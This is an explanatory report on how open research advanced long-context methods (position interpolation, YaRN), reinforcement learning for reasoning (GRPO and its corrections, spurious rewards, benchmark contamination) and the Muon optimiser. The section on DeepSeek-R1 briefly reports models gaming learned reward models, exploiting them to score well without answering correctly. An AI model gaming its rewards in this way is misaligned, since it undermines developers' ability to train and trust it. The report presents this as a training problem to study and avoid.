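On 27 June, days after kaiokendev's discovery had spread on Reddit, Meta released a paper with the same idea. The method, which Meta called position interpolation, replaces position *m* with *mL*/*L′*, where *L* is the old window and *L′* the new one. According to the paper, Meta's team learned of SuperHOT just before release. kaiokendev learned of the paper the day it came out and expressed surprise that two places had found the method at once. The two discoveries look independent, because Meta had by then fine-tuned LLaMA models of four sizes, some on 128 A100 chips, and probably could not have done all of that in the days after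 SuperHOT appeared.

Meta contributed a proof and careful measurements. The proof shows that attention scores between two trained positions cannot stray far from the scores at those positions. The bound is about 600 times tighter than the known bound for positions outside the range. The measurements on books, again for the 7-billion-parameter model, were as follows:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Perplexity at 8,192 tokens |
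|---|---|---|
| Longer text only | 10,000 | 7.69 |
| Position interpolation | 0 | 16.10 |
| Position interpolation | 200 | 7.12 |
| Position interpolation | 1,000 | 6.95 |

The team also hid a five-digit number in a long document and asked the model for it. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, the interpolated models could find it anywhere in windows of up to 32,768 tokens, though a model had to succeed only one time in five to pass. By this measure, position interpolation extended the window further in 200 steps than ordinary fine-tuning did in 10,000, a compute-equivalent gain of more than 50 on this task.

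Extending the window also made the models somewhat worse at short texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.2% with an 8,192-token window and to 64.7% with a 32,768-token window.

### Slowing some rotations more than others

Within days of Meta's paper, someone called bloc97 posted an improvement on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers and one that researchers have since studied. bloc97 had read about both SuperHOT and Meta's version and saw a flaw in them. Dividing every position by four slows all 64 pairs equally, including the fast ones that tell neighbouring tokens apart. The alternative, "NTK-aware" scaling, leaves positions alone and changes the base of the speed formula from *b* = 10,000 to

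*b′* = *b* · *s*^(*d*/(*d*−2))

where *s* is the stretching factor. For *s* = 4 and *d* = 128, the new base is about 40,900. The fastest pair then keeps its speed, the slowest turns exactly four times as slowly, and the rest fall in between. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn, which suggested that they need fast-changing inputs to pick up fine detail.)

NTK-aware scaling took three lines of code. bloc97 worked it out over lunch and lacked the means to fine-tune a model, so the first test used LLaMA as Meta had released it. Later measurements by Peng and colleagues support the claim that the method worked at 4,096 tokens without fine-tuning. On a set of mathematical papers, NTK-aware scaling with *s* = 4 gave a perplexity of 3.84 at that length, against 6.39 for position interpolation. It failed at the full 8,192 tokens because some pairs still turned to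 angles outside the trained range, so users had to set *s* higher than the factor by which they wanted to extend the context.

Two fixes followed, again in public. A user called emozilla proposed on Reddit to raise *s* only as the text grows, so that short texts keep the original formula. This is "dynamic" scaling. bloc97 then posted a more selective rule, "NTK-by-parts", as a proposed change to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It counts the full turns *r* that each pair completes within the original window:

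- If *r* is above 32, the pair keeps its speed, because it already covers every angle many times.
- If *r* is below 1, the rule divides its speed by *s*, as position interpolation does.
- In between, the new speed is (1 − γ)θ/*s* + γθ, with γ = (*r* − 1)/31.

For LLaMA's window of 2,048 tokens, this leaves 17 of the 64 pairs unchanged, slows 23 fully and blends the other 24.

On 31 August, bloc97 (Bowen Peng) and emozilla (Jeffrey Quesnelle) published *YaRN*. Both were at Nous Research, which develops open models, and one of their co-authors worked at the University of Geneva and the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. YaRN combines NTK-by-parts with a small correction to attention. The correction multiplies every attention score by (0.1 ln *s* + 1)², which is about 1.3 when *s* is 4, so that the model gives more weight to the highest-scoring tokens. This adds no computation at run time, since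 a program can build the correction into the rotations in advance.

Peng and colleagues compared all four methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using the mathematical papers. The unmodified model's perplexity at 2,048 tokens was 4.05.

| Method | No fine-tuning, *s* = 4, at 8,192 tokens | 400 steps, *s* = 16, at 2,048 tokens | 400 steps, *s* = 16, at 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | 6.18 | 5.70 | 3.57 |
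| NTK-aware | over 10 | 4.39 | 8.49 |
| NTK-by-parts | 4.11 | 4.14 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 3.65 | 4.19 | 2.77 |

After fine-tuning, nearly all of the improvement over position interpolation comes from NTK-by-parts. The attention correction matters mainly without fine-tuning. The results also help explain a disagreement about NTK-aware scaling. An EleutherAI blog post on these methods describes it as worse than position interpolation after fine-tuning, and *llama* (cebtenzzre, 2023), a proposal to add the newer methods to the program llama.cpp, reports that such fine-tuning did not converge. In this comparison, NTK-aware scaling did better than position interpolation at every length up to 16,384 and failed only at the full 32,768.

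The table overstates YaRN's advantage in one respect, because Meta had used more than 400 training steps for position interpolation. When Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 to 8,192 tokens, YaRN reached a perplexity of 3.35 after 400 steps, and position interpolation reached 3.34 after 1,000. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.5, much smaller than the gain from the first advance.

Extending the smallest LLaMA to 32,768 tokens took only 128 chip-hours, about 0.16% of the chip-hours Meta used to pretrain it. For Llama 2, the group trained on passages of 65,536 tokens, and the resulting model still worked at 131,072. It found a number hidden in the text 99.4% of the time. The paper's benchmarks show some losses from YaRN, although it describes the method as having "no downsides". The extended LLaMA dropped from 35.7% to 30.0% on the MMLU exam, but the Llama 2 models lost less.

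### From Reddit to technical reports

Developers adopted these methods quickly. Alibaba's first Qwen model, Qwen 7B, used dynamic NTK scaling before the YaRN paper came out. Meta's programming model Code Llama raised the base from 10,000 to 1 million. Peng and colleagues count this as a use of bloc97's method, but Meta called it "adjusted base frequency", so it may have been another independent discovery. In September, *PoSE* (2023), an academic paper on training for long contexts with less compute, presented linear, NTK and YaRN scaling as the standard options.

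The survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025) reports that ChatGLM2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, used position interpolation and that InternLM2 used NTK scaling. It also reports that DeepSeek used YaRN in every main model from V2 in May 2024 to R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) give YaRN's thresholds as 1 and 32, the values Peng and colleagues had found by experiment on LLaMA.

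DeepSeek extended V3's context window from 4,096 tokens to 32,768 and then to 131,072, training for 1,000 steps at each stage. The batch sizes in its report imply about 126 billion tokens of training, some 50 times what Peng and colleagues used to reach the same length with Llama 2.

*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024), from a group at Princeton, gives a good reason to train for longer. It reports that models extended with minimal training fail even a simple test of finding one stated fact in a long document. YaRN's 99.4% is compatible with this result because its test hid the number in meaningless filler, where it is easy to spot. Peng and colleagues had already warned that low perplexity may not show that a model can use all of its context.

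By 2026, the computation and memory that attention requires had become a bigger obstacle than handling token positions. In ordinary attention, every token attends to all earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with a one-million-token window that compress earlier text and, in some layers, attend to only part of it. At that length, the larger model needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 did and 10% of the memory for earlier tokens. Researchers were also still refining the older method, as in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026).

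### How much depended on the release

All of these methods change a calculation inside the attention layers, so kaiokendev and bloc97 could not have tested their ideas without released weights. But Meta already had the weights and reached position interpolation at about the same time, so the release of LLaMA seems to have brought this first step forward by only a few days.

The case that open release contributed is stronger for the later steps. No company is known to have found NTK-by-parts or the attention correction independently, and the work on them used several shared artefacts. Peng and colleagues derived the correction by testing four sizes of LLaMA. They checked it on RedPajama, a public dataset chosen as the closest available match to LLaMA's training data. Even so, Code Llama suggests that Meta was working along similar lines and might eventually have found these methods itself.

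Hobbyists could have tried the same change before LLaMA existed, because two earlier open-weight models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, also used RoPE. Availability alone therefore does not explain the timing. LLaMA was a better model, so more people probably wanted to use it and ran into its limit.

Closed developers may also have known some of this already. kaiokendev chose to extend the context window by a factor of four after noticing that OpenAI kept raising its own context windows by the same factor. OpenAI did not publish how it extended them.

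## Reinforcement learning for reasoning after DeepSeek-R1

Long context windows became more valuable once developers began training models to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that this made models much better at mathematics and code, but OpenAI did not publish the training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how it was trained. Researchers reproduced the main effect on small models within days and found flaws in the algorithm within about two months. They then discovered that the base model most of them were using improved even when its rewards were random.

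### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores the language model's answers. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can score them instead, returning 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For code, the program can run tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) credits open recipes such as Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute published in late 2024, with giving this approach its present form.

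The algorithm follows from a short calculation. As in the formulas for DPO, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability of answer *y* to question *x*, and *r*(*y*) is the reward. To raise the average reward, developers adjust the weights in the direction given by the average of

(*r*(*y*) − *b*) ∇ log π(*y*|*x*)

over answers that the model itself generates. Here ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes the answer more likely. The baseline *b* can be any number that does not depend on the answer, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one and the terms with *b* cancel on average. If *b* is close to the reward that the model usually gets on that question, the estimate is much less noisy. The difference *r* − *b* is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

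PPO estimates *b* with a second network, the value model, which is typically as large as the language model. It has to predict the final reward from every partial answer, which is hard to learn when only finished answers receive a score. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value model. GRPO generates a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary:

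*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and two answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

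Generating answers is slow, so developers usually update the model several times on each batch, and by the later updates it differs from the model that wrote the answers. Like PPO, GRPO corrects for this by computing the ratio *w* of each token's current probability to its probability when the answer was written. It then uses the smaller of *wA* and clip(*w*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*, where clip keeps *w* between the two limits. With the usual ε of 0.2, an update stops raising a token's probability once it is 20% above its old value, and stops lowering it once it is 20% below. GRPO averages these terms over the tokens in each answer and then over the group, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

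DeepSeek first tried GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using 144,000 questions and sampling 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K. These experiments still used a learned reward model.

### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its 671-billion-parameter V3 base model, without showing it any example solutions. Fixed rules determined the reward, half for a correct final answer and half for putting the working between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because, in long training runs, the language model learns to score well without answering correctly.

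An expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and that training lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its working and tried other approaches. In one such passage, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment", the model broke off with "Wait, wait".

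R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning, another round of fine-tuning, and a final stage of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. It used the learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led the model to exploit them.

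DeepSeek published the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and several smaller Qwen and Llama models that it had fine-tuned on R1's output, but it did not release the training questions or training code. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, suggests that the missing information mattered. DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, while the DAPO team got 30% by running ordinary GRPO on the same base model.

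### The first replications

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TinyZero*, reproduced the effect within days on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The Berkeley team started from a Qwen2.5 base model with 3 billion parameters. According to the *TinyZero* documentation, the model learned to check its attempts and search for alternatives, and readers could repeat the experiment for less than $30. The Independent's headline, "DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game", overstated the result, because the team had reproduced a training effect in simple number tasks, not a general model like R1. Meanwhile, Hugging Face started Open-R1, a public project to rebuild the missing data and training code.

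*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison. It ran GRPO on ten base models, training each on about 8,000 problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Base model | Average of six tests, before and after (%) | MATH-500, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | 4.2 → 15.8 |
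| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | 13.6 → 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | 19.4 → 39.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | 43.6 → 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | 64.6 → 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.2 → 59.5 | 63.6 → 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9 → 61.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 |

All ten models improved, but they learned different things. Before training, Mistral Small rarely checked its work or backtracked; afterwards, it did so in about half of its answers. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models did both from the start and hardly changed. Some of Mistral 7B's answers grew longer only because they had turned into gibberish in several languages.

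*SimpleRL-Zoo* also disputes *DeepSeekMath*'s finding that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. If that were so, the base model would catch up when allowed many attempts at each problem. But the trained Mistral Small stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead of its base model when both were allowed up to 128 attempts per problem.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the "aha moment" came from reinforcement learning. On 500 MATH questions, DeepSeek's V3 base model wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but the answers that included reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

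Only this last study needed DeepSeek's own large models. TinyZero and SimpleRL-Zoo took their method from DeepSeek's reports and most of their base models from other companies. TinyZero also relied on veRL, an open training program. GRPO had been public for eleven months when R1 appeared, and anyone could have combined it with rule-based rewards in 2024. R1 probably helped the replications most by providing evidence that such a simple method worked at scale.

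### Three corrections to GRPO

Liu and colleagues found that two of the divisions in GRPO bias the training. Dividing by the length of the answer reduces the penalty per token for long wrong answers. An advantage of −0.58 becomes −0.0058 per token in a 100-token answer but −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. The model therefore learns to write at length when it is wrong, which explains some of the growth in answer length that people had taken for deeper reasoning. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right. The standard deviation is 0.33 when one answer in eight is correct and 0.5 when four are, so the harder question counts about 1.5 times as much.

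Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", removes both divisions. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B with it gave about the same accuracy as GRPO but much shorter wrong answers, which saved computing time. The group also used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight A100 chips. They found the length bias in the code of all five popular open training projects they checked, even though each was meant to run PPO, whose formula has no such division. Anyone could find the error because the code was public, but sharing code had probably also helped spread it.

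To close the gap with DeepSeek's 47% on AIME 2024, DAPO added changes to ordinary GRPO one at a time and measured the score after each.

| Change | What it does | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Clip-Higher | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Penalises answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
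| Token-level loss | Gives every token the same weight, whatever the length of its answer | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces groups that are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Clip-Higher counters the loss of variety in answers that clipping can cause. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it is clipped, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability. Likely tokens therefore become still more likely, and the model soon writes nearly identical answers to the same question. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 times the old probability and leaves the lower limit at 0.8 times. Dynamic sampling replaces groups whose advantages are all zero, which become more common as the model improves. DAPO keeps generating answers until the batch is filled with questions that have both correct and incorrect answers.

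DAPO passed DeepSeek's score in half as many steps. This isn't a compute-equivalent gain of 2, because dynamic sampling generates extra answers and discards them. Each gain in the table also depends on the order in which the DAPO team added the changes. They published their code and a dataset of 17,000 problems, so others could try a different order.

Alibaba's Qwen team (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that GRPO can make larger models collapse beyond recovery, and attributes this to the ratio *w*. GRPO calculates *w* separately for every token from a single sample, so it is noisy, and the noise builds up over long answers. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10% of the subnetworks activated for the same answer were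 different after each update, and the token ratios fluctuated widely.

Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

*s* = (π_new(*y*|*x*) / π_old(*y*|*x*))^(1/|*y*|)

GSPO clips whole answers within very tight limits. Its upper limit of 1.0004 allows the total probability of a 1,000-token answer to grow by a factor of about 1.5. GSPO discarded roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but still improved the model more with the same compute. Developers also no longer had to force the model to reuse its earlier selection of subnetworks, a workaround that added overhead. Zheng and colleagues present GSPO's advantage as training curves without quantifying it, but Alibaba used GSPO to train its later Qwen3 models.

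GSPO works, but the explanation for why it works may be wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a test that kept GSPO's clipping but removed its reweighting by *s*, using the same kind of Qwen3 model. The learning curves with and without the reweighting mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's gains come from the clipping.

Most of the 2026 successors try to assign credit more precisely. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) combines GRPO's token ratios with GSPO's answer ratio, because a single ratio hides which tokens mattered. *HISPO* (2026) uses segments longer than a token but shorter than the answer, divided according to how uncertain the model was at each point. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) gives more weight to tokens that the model's attention patterns identify as important, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*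 (2026) returns to the length problem in GSPO. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applies R1-Zero's approach to a model with a trillion parameters. Ordinary GRPO is still used, for example in the search-agent study of September 2026, which trained a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters.

### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported an experiment that cast doubt on much of this work. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times, changing only the reward, and tested it on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems. The gains below come from the first version of the paper.

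| An answer earned the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| it was correct | 29.1 |
| it matched the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss came up heads | 21.4 |
| it contained a box for the final answer | 13.8 |

The random reward contained no information about mathematics but produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse with random rewards. It also reports that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5 came out.

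*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from coin-toss rewards to clipping, without which the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel. Clipping blocks updates that would lower the probability further once it is more than 20% below its old value, and updates that would raise it further once it is more than 20% above. For a token that started at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects balance. For one that started at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can block only decreases, leaving a net upward push. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to reason by writing Python code, which it does not run.

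Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Liu and colleagues had found in March that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 with the bare question, 50.6% with Alibaba's standard prompt and 0% with DeepSeek's. They suspected that Alibaba had pretrained the model on questions joined directly to their answers. Dropping Alibaba's prompt thus raised the score by 18 points, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Shao's group itself reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised the score by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat good prompting without training.

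### Test questions in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's training data included the test questions. The group, mostly at Fudan University, gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often they completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
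| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 |

Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions. A model cannot work out the answer when part of the question is missing, so this is strong evidence that the questions, and probably their solutions, were in Qwen's training data. The sharp drop in its accuracy on tests published after its release also supports this.

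The group then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination, rather than skill at mathematics, explained the earlier results.

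The first experiment is more convincing than the second, because long sums differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. The group measured typical token probabilities near 0.5 in the ten-step sums. Clipping has no bias at that level, so Shao and colleagues' explanation also predicts that random rewards would fail there. The two explanations are compatible, because if clipping strengthens outputs that a model already gives high probability, memorised answers would be among the first strengthened.

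Replies to the contamination explanation are divided. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the evidence of contamination covers only test questions, not training questions. It also notes that Shao's group left out Qwen's usual instruction to put the answer in a box, which can shift the starting score considerably. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation, that strong models of any family benefit from random rewards, and cites gains on models other than Qwen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation. In a model that Shao's group trained with spurious rewards and released, it finds signs of recall on MATH-500 but not on LiveMathBench. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern, while Llama and OLMo do not.

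Fully open models helped separate these explanations. OLMo's training data are public, which makes it a better control than Qwen, and Shao and colleagues found that OLMo 2 improved only with correct rewards. OLMo's intermediate checkpoints later allowed a finer test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two of them on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other, so the difference must lie in the starting model. Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. On this account, random updates can bring out a skill that the model already has and the prompt evokes, even if the model has not memorised the questions.

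These experiments narrowed the question, but *Checking the Checkers* still called it open in October 2026 because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The studies do agree that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark released before the model.

### The effect of sharing one base model

Most of the early replications started from Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues suggest this was partly because Qwen produced correct answers more often than the other base models they tried, which gave reinforcement learning more successes to reward. Using the same model also made results quick to compare. The DAPO team could compare its 50% with DeepSeek's 47% only because both had trained Qwen2.5-32B, and it concluded from the 17-point gap in its first run that the published recipe was missing something. A common model made mistakes easier to find, too. Wu and colleagues, for example,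 could repeat Shao's experiment on the same weights one month later.

But when researchers all use one model, they can mistake its peculiarities for facts about reinforcement learning. Qwen had memorized parts of old tests, was sensitive to prompts and tended to reason in code, so agreement between groups was weak evidence when all of them had trained Qwen. The same problem affects the corrections to GRPO. DAPO and Dr. GRPO reported their main scores on AIME 2024, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete a fifth of those questions from memory. Comparing two algorithms on the same model removes some of the problem, since both start with the same memorized material, but an algorithm that only improved recall of that material would still appear to improve reasoning.

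SimpleRL-Zoo shows that correct rewards do work on other model families. It also shows why researchers might prefer Qwen. After the same training, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 22%, barely half of Qwen2.5-7B's score before training. Shao's and Wu's groups both recommended testing on several model families, and Wu's group also recommended using benchmarks that the models cannot have seen.

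## Optimisers and pretraining methods developed in the open

Researchers who study reinforcement learning can start from an existing model such as Qwen, but those testing a new pretraining method have to train a model from scratch, because finished weights already carry the effects of the old method. Working training code, public datasets, strong baselines and other developers' accounts of what they tried help them more than released weights do. The Muon optimiser, for example, came out of a public competition in 2024, and by 2026 developers were using it to train some of the largest open-weight models.

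### The NanoGPT speedrun

In May 2024, public code by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, could train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) in 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. The researcher Keller Jordan turned this into a race called the NanoGPT speedrun, with rules and results in a public repository, *Modded-NanoGPT*. A run must reach an average loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27) on held-out text from FineWeb, Hugging Face's public collection of web pages.

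Entrants may change the model, the optimiser and the batch size, but not the stream of training or test text. They must supply enough repeat runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. Entries that only speed up the program, without changing the learning method, are exempt from this requirement.

The table shows some of the records. The last record comes from Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), a copy of a post by Yiping Wang about AI-driven research at the company Recursive.

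| Date | Minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate, rotary embeddings |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Several changes to the model, including normalised queries and keys |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | A faster attention program with a much longer window |
| January 2025 | 2.99 | Several changes to attention and the optimisers |
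| October 2025 | 2.35 | NorMuon, a refinement of Muon |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | Work by Recursive |

By October 2025, a record run used 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for the baseline. Time per token fell by only about 30%, so most of the speed-up came from learning more from each token.

Many *Modded-NanoGPT* entries applied published ideas, such as YaRN, a context-extension method that hobbyists had developed on LLaMA, and a cap on output scores from Google's Gemma 2. Contributors cut the record time by a fifth in the three months after July 2025, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements responsible had not appeared outside the repository.

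Jordan saw the speedrun as a way to correct a common fault in optimiser research, where inventors tend to tune their own method more carefully than AdamW, the usual baseline. The speedrun contributor varunneal quotes him on papers about new optimisers: "I only trust speedruns." Anyone who could tune AdamW to learn as much per step as Muon could take the record by switching back to AdamW, because each AdamW step takes less time. Muon was still part of the record run a year after its debut.

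Public logs also exposed mistakes. One contributor's statistical tests showed that up to four records from mid-2025 had probably just missed the target, with a loss of 3.281. Jordan blamed a change made while re-timing an earlier record, and let the affected records stand.

The speedrun's obvious weakness is its tiny model, and Jordan concedes that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at scale. But many also worked on somewhat larger models. When Jordan scaled the recipe to 350 million parameters, the first attempt took 29.3 minutes, compared with 5.8 hours for Karpathy's code at that size. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that training a model to the level of the original GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. Karpathy's program had taken many of its recent improvements from the speedrun.

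AI agents have also used the speedrun's public history. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turned that history into 19 tasks, in which an agent receives the code of one record and tries to reproduce the next. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents competing in a version of the race that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. After about 10,000 runs, the better agent needed 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. Both agents relied on methods that people had posted in the repository. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent beat the baseline. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 models, the best reached 2,726 steps, but the human record had fallen to 2,600.

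### How Muon works

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Muon handles each weight matrix *W* inside the network as follows:

1. Compute the gradient *G* and add it to a fading sum of earlier gradients, *M* ← 0.95*M* + *G*. This is momentum, which smooths out the noise between batches.
2. Any matrix stretches its input by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions. These amounts are its singular values. Replace *M* with a matrix *O* that has the same directions but singular values all close to 1.
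3. Update the weights, *W* ← *W* − η*O*, where η is the learning rate.

Calculating singular values exactly would be too slow. Muon instead divides *M* by its overall size and repeats a formula called a Newton–Schulz iteration five times:

*X* ← 3.4445*X* − 4.7750(*XX*ᵀ)*X* + 2.0315(*XX*ᵀ)²*X*

Each pass keeps the directions unchanged and turns every singular value σ into 3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵. Small values grow quickly, and larger ones settle between about 0.7 and 1.1. The method needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very fast.

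Suppose *M* has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It stretches the direction (1, 1) by 9 and the direction (1, −1) by 1. Its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √82, or 9.06. Dividing by that gives singular values of 0.99 and 0.11, and the five passes change them like this:

| Pass | Direction (1, 1) | Direction (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
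| 2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The resulting matrix has rows (0.73, −0.02) and (−0.02, 0.73). One direction was nine times as strong as the other, and now the two are nearly equal in strength.

For each weight separately, AdamW divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. All weights then move by similar amounts, whatever the size of their gradients. If the gradient in the example stayed the same for many steps, AdamW would turn all four entries into 1. That matrix stretches (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 0, so the weaker direction disappears from the update. Real matrices have thousands of directions and the effect is less extreme, but Jordan found that a few directions typically dominated AdamW's updates. Jordan guessed that the weak directions also matter for learning.

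Muon stores one number per weight, while AdamW stores two, and in the speedrun Muon added less than 2% to the running time. It applies only to matrices inside the network, and developers usually use AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and single numbers such as biases.

Researchers had tried evening out singular values with slower methods since 2015, before the speedrun began. Jordan took the Newton–Schulz iteration from a draft that Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had shared. The speedrun produced a fast version of the method and a public demonstration that it worked.

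### From the speedrun to Kimi K2

Jordan had tested Muon on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and did not know whether it would work on much larger ones. In the Moonshot report *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found that Muon's advantage faded as they trained larger models on more text, so they made two changes.

One of Moonshot's changes to Muon was adding weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without it, some weights grew too large for the 16-bit number format to store precisely. When Moonshot trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, plain Muon learned faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss than either plain Muon or AdamW. Contributors to the speedrun's 350-million-parameter race added weight decay in the same month.

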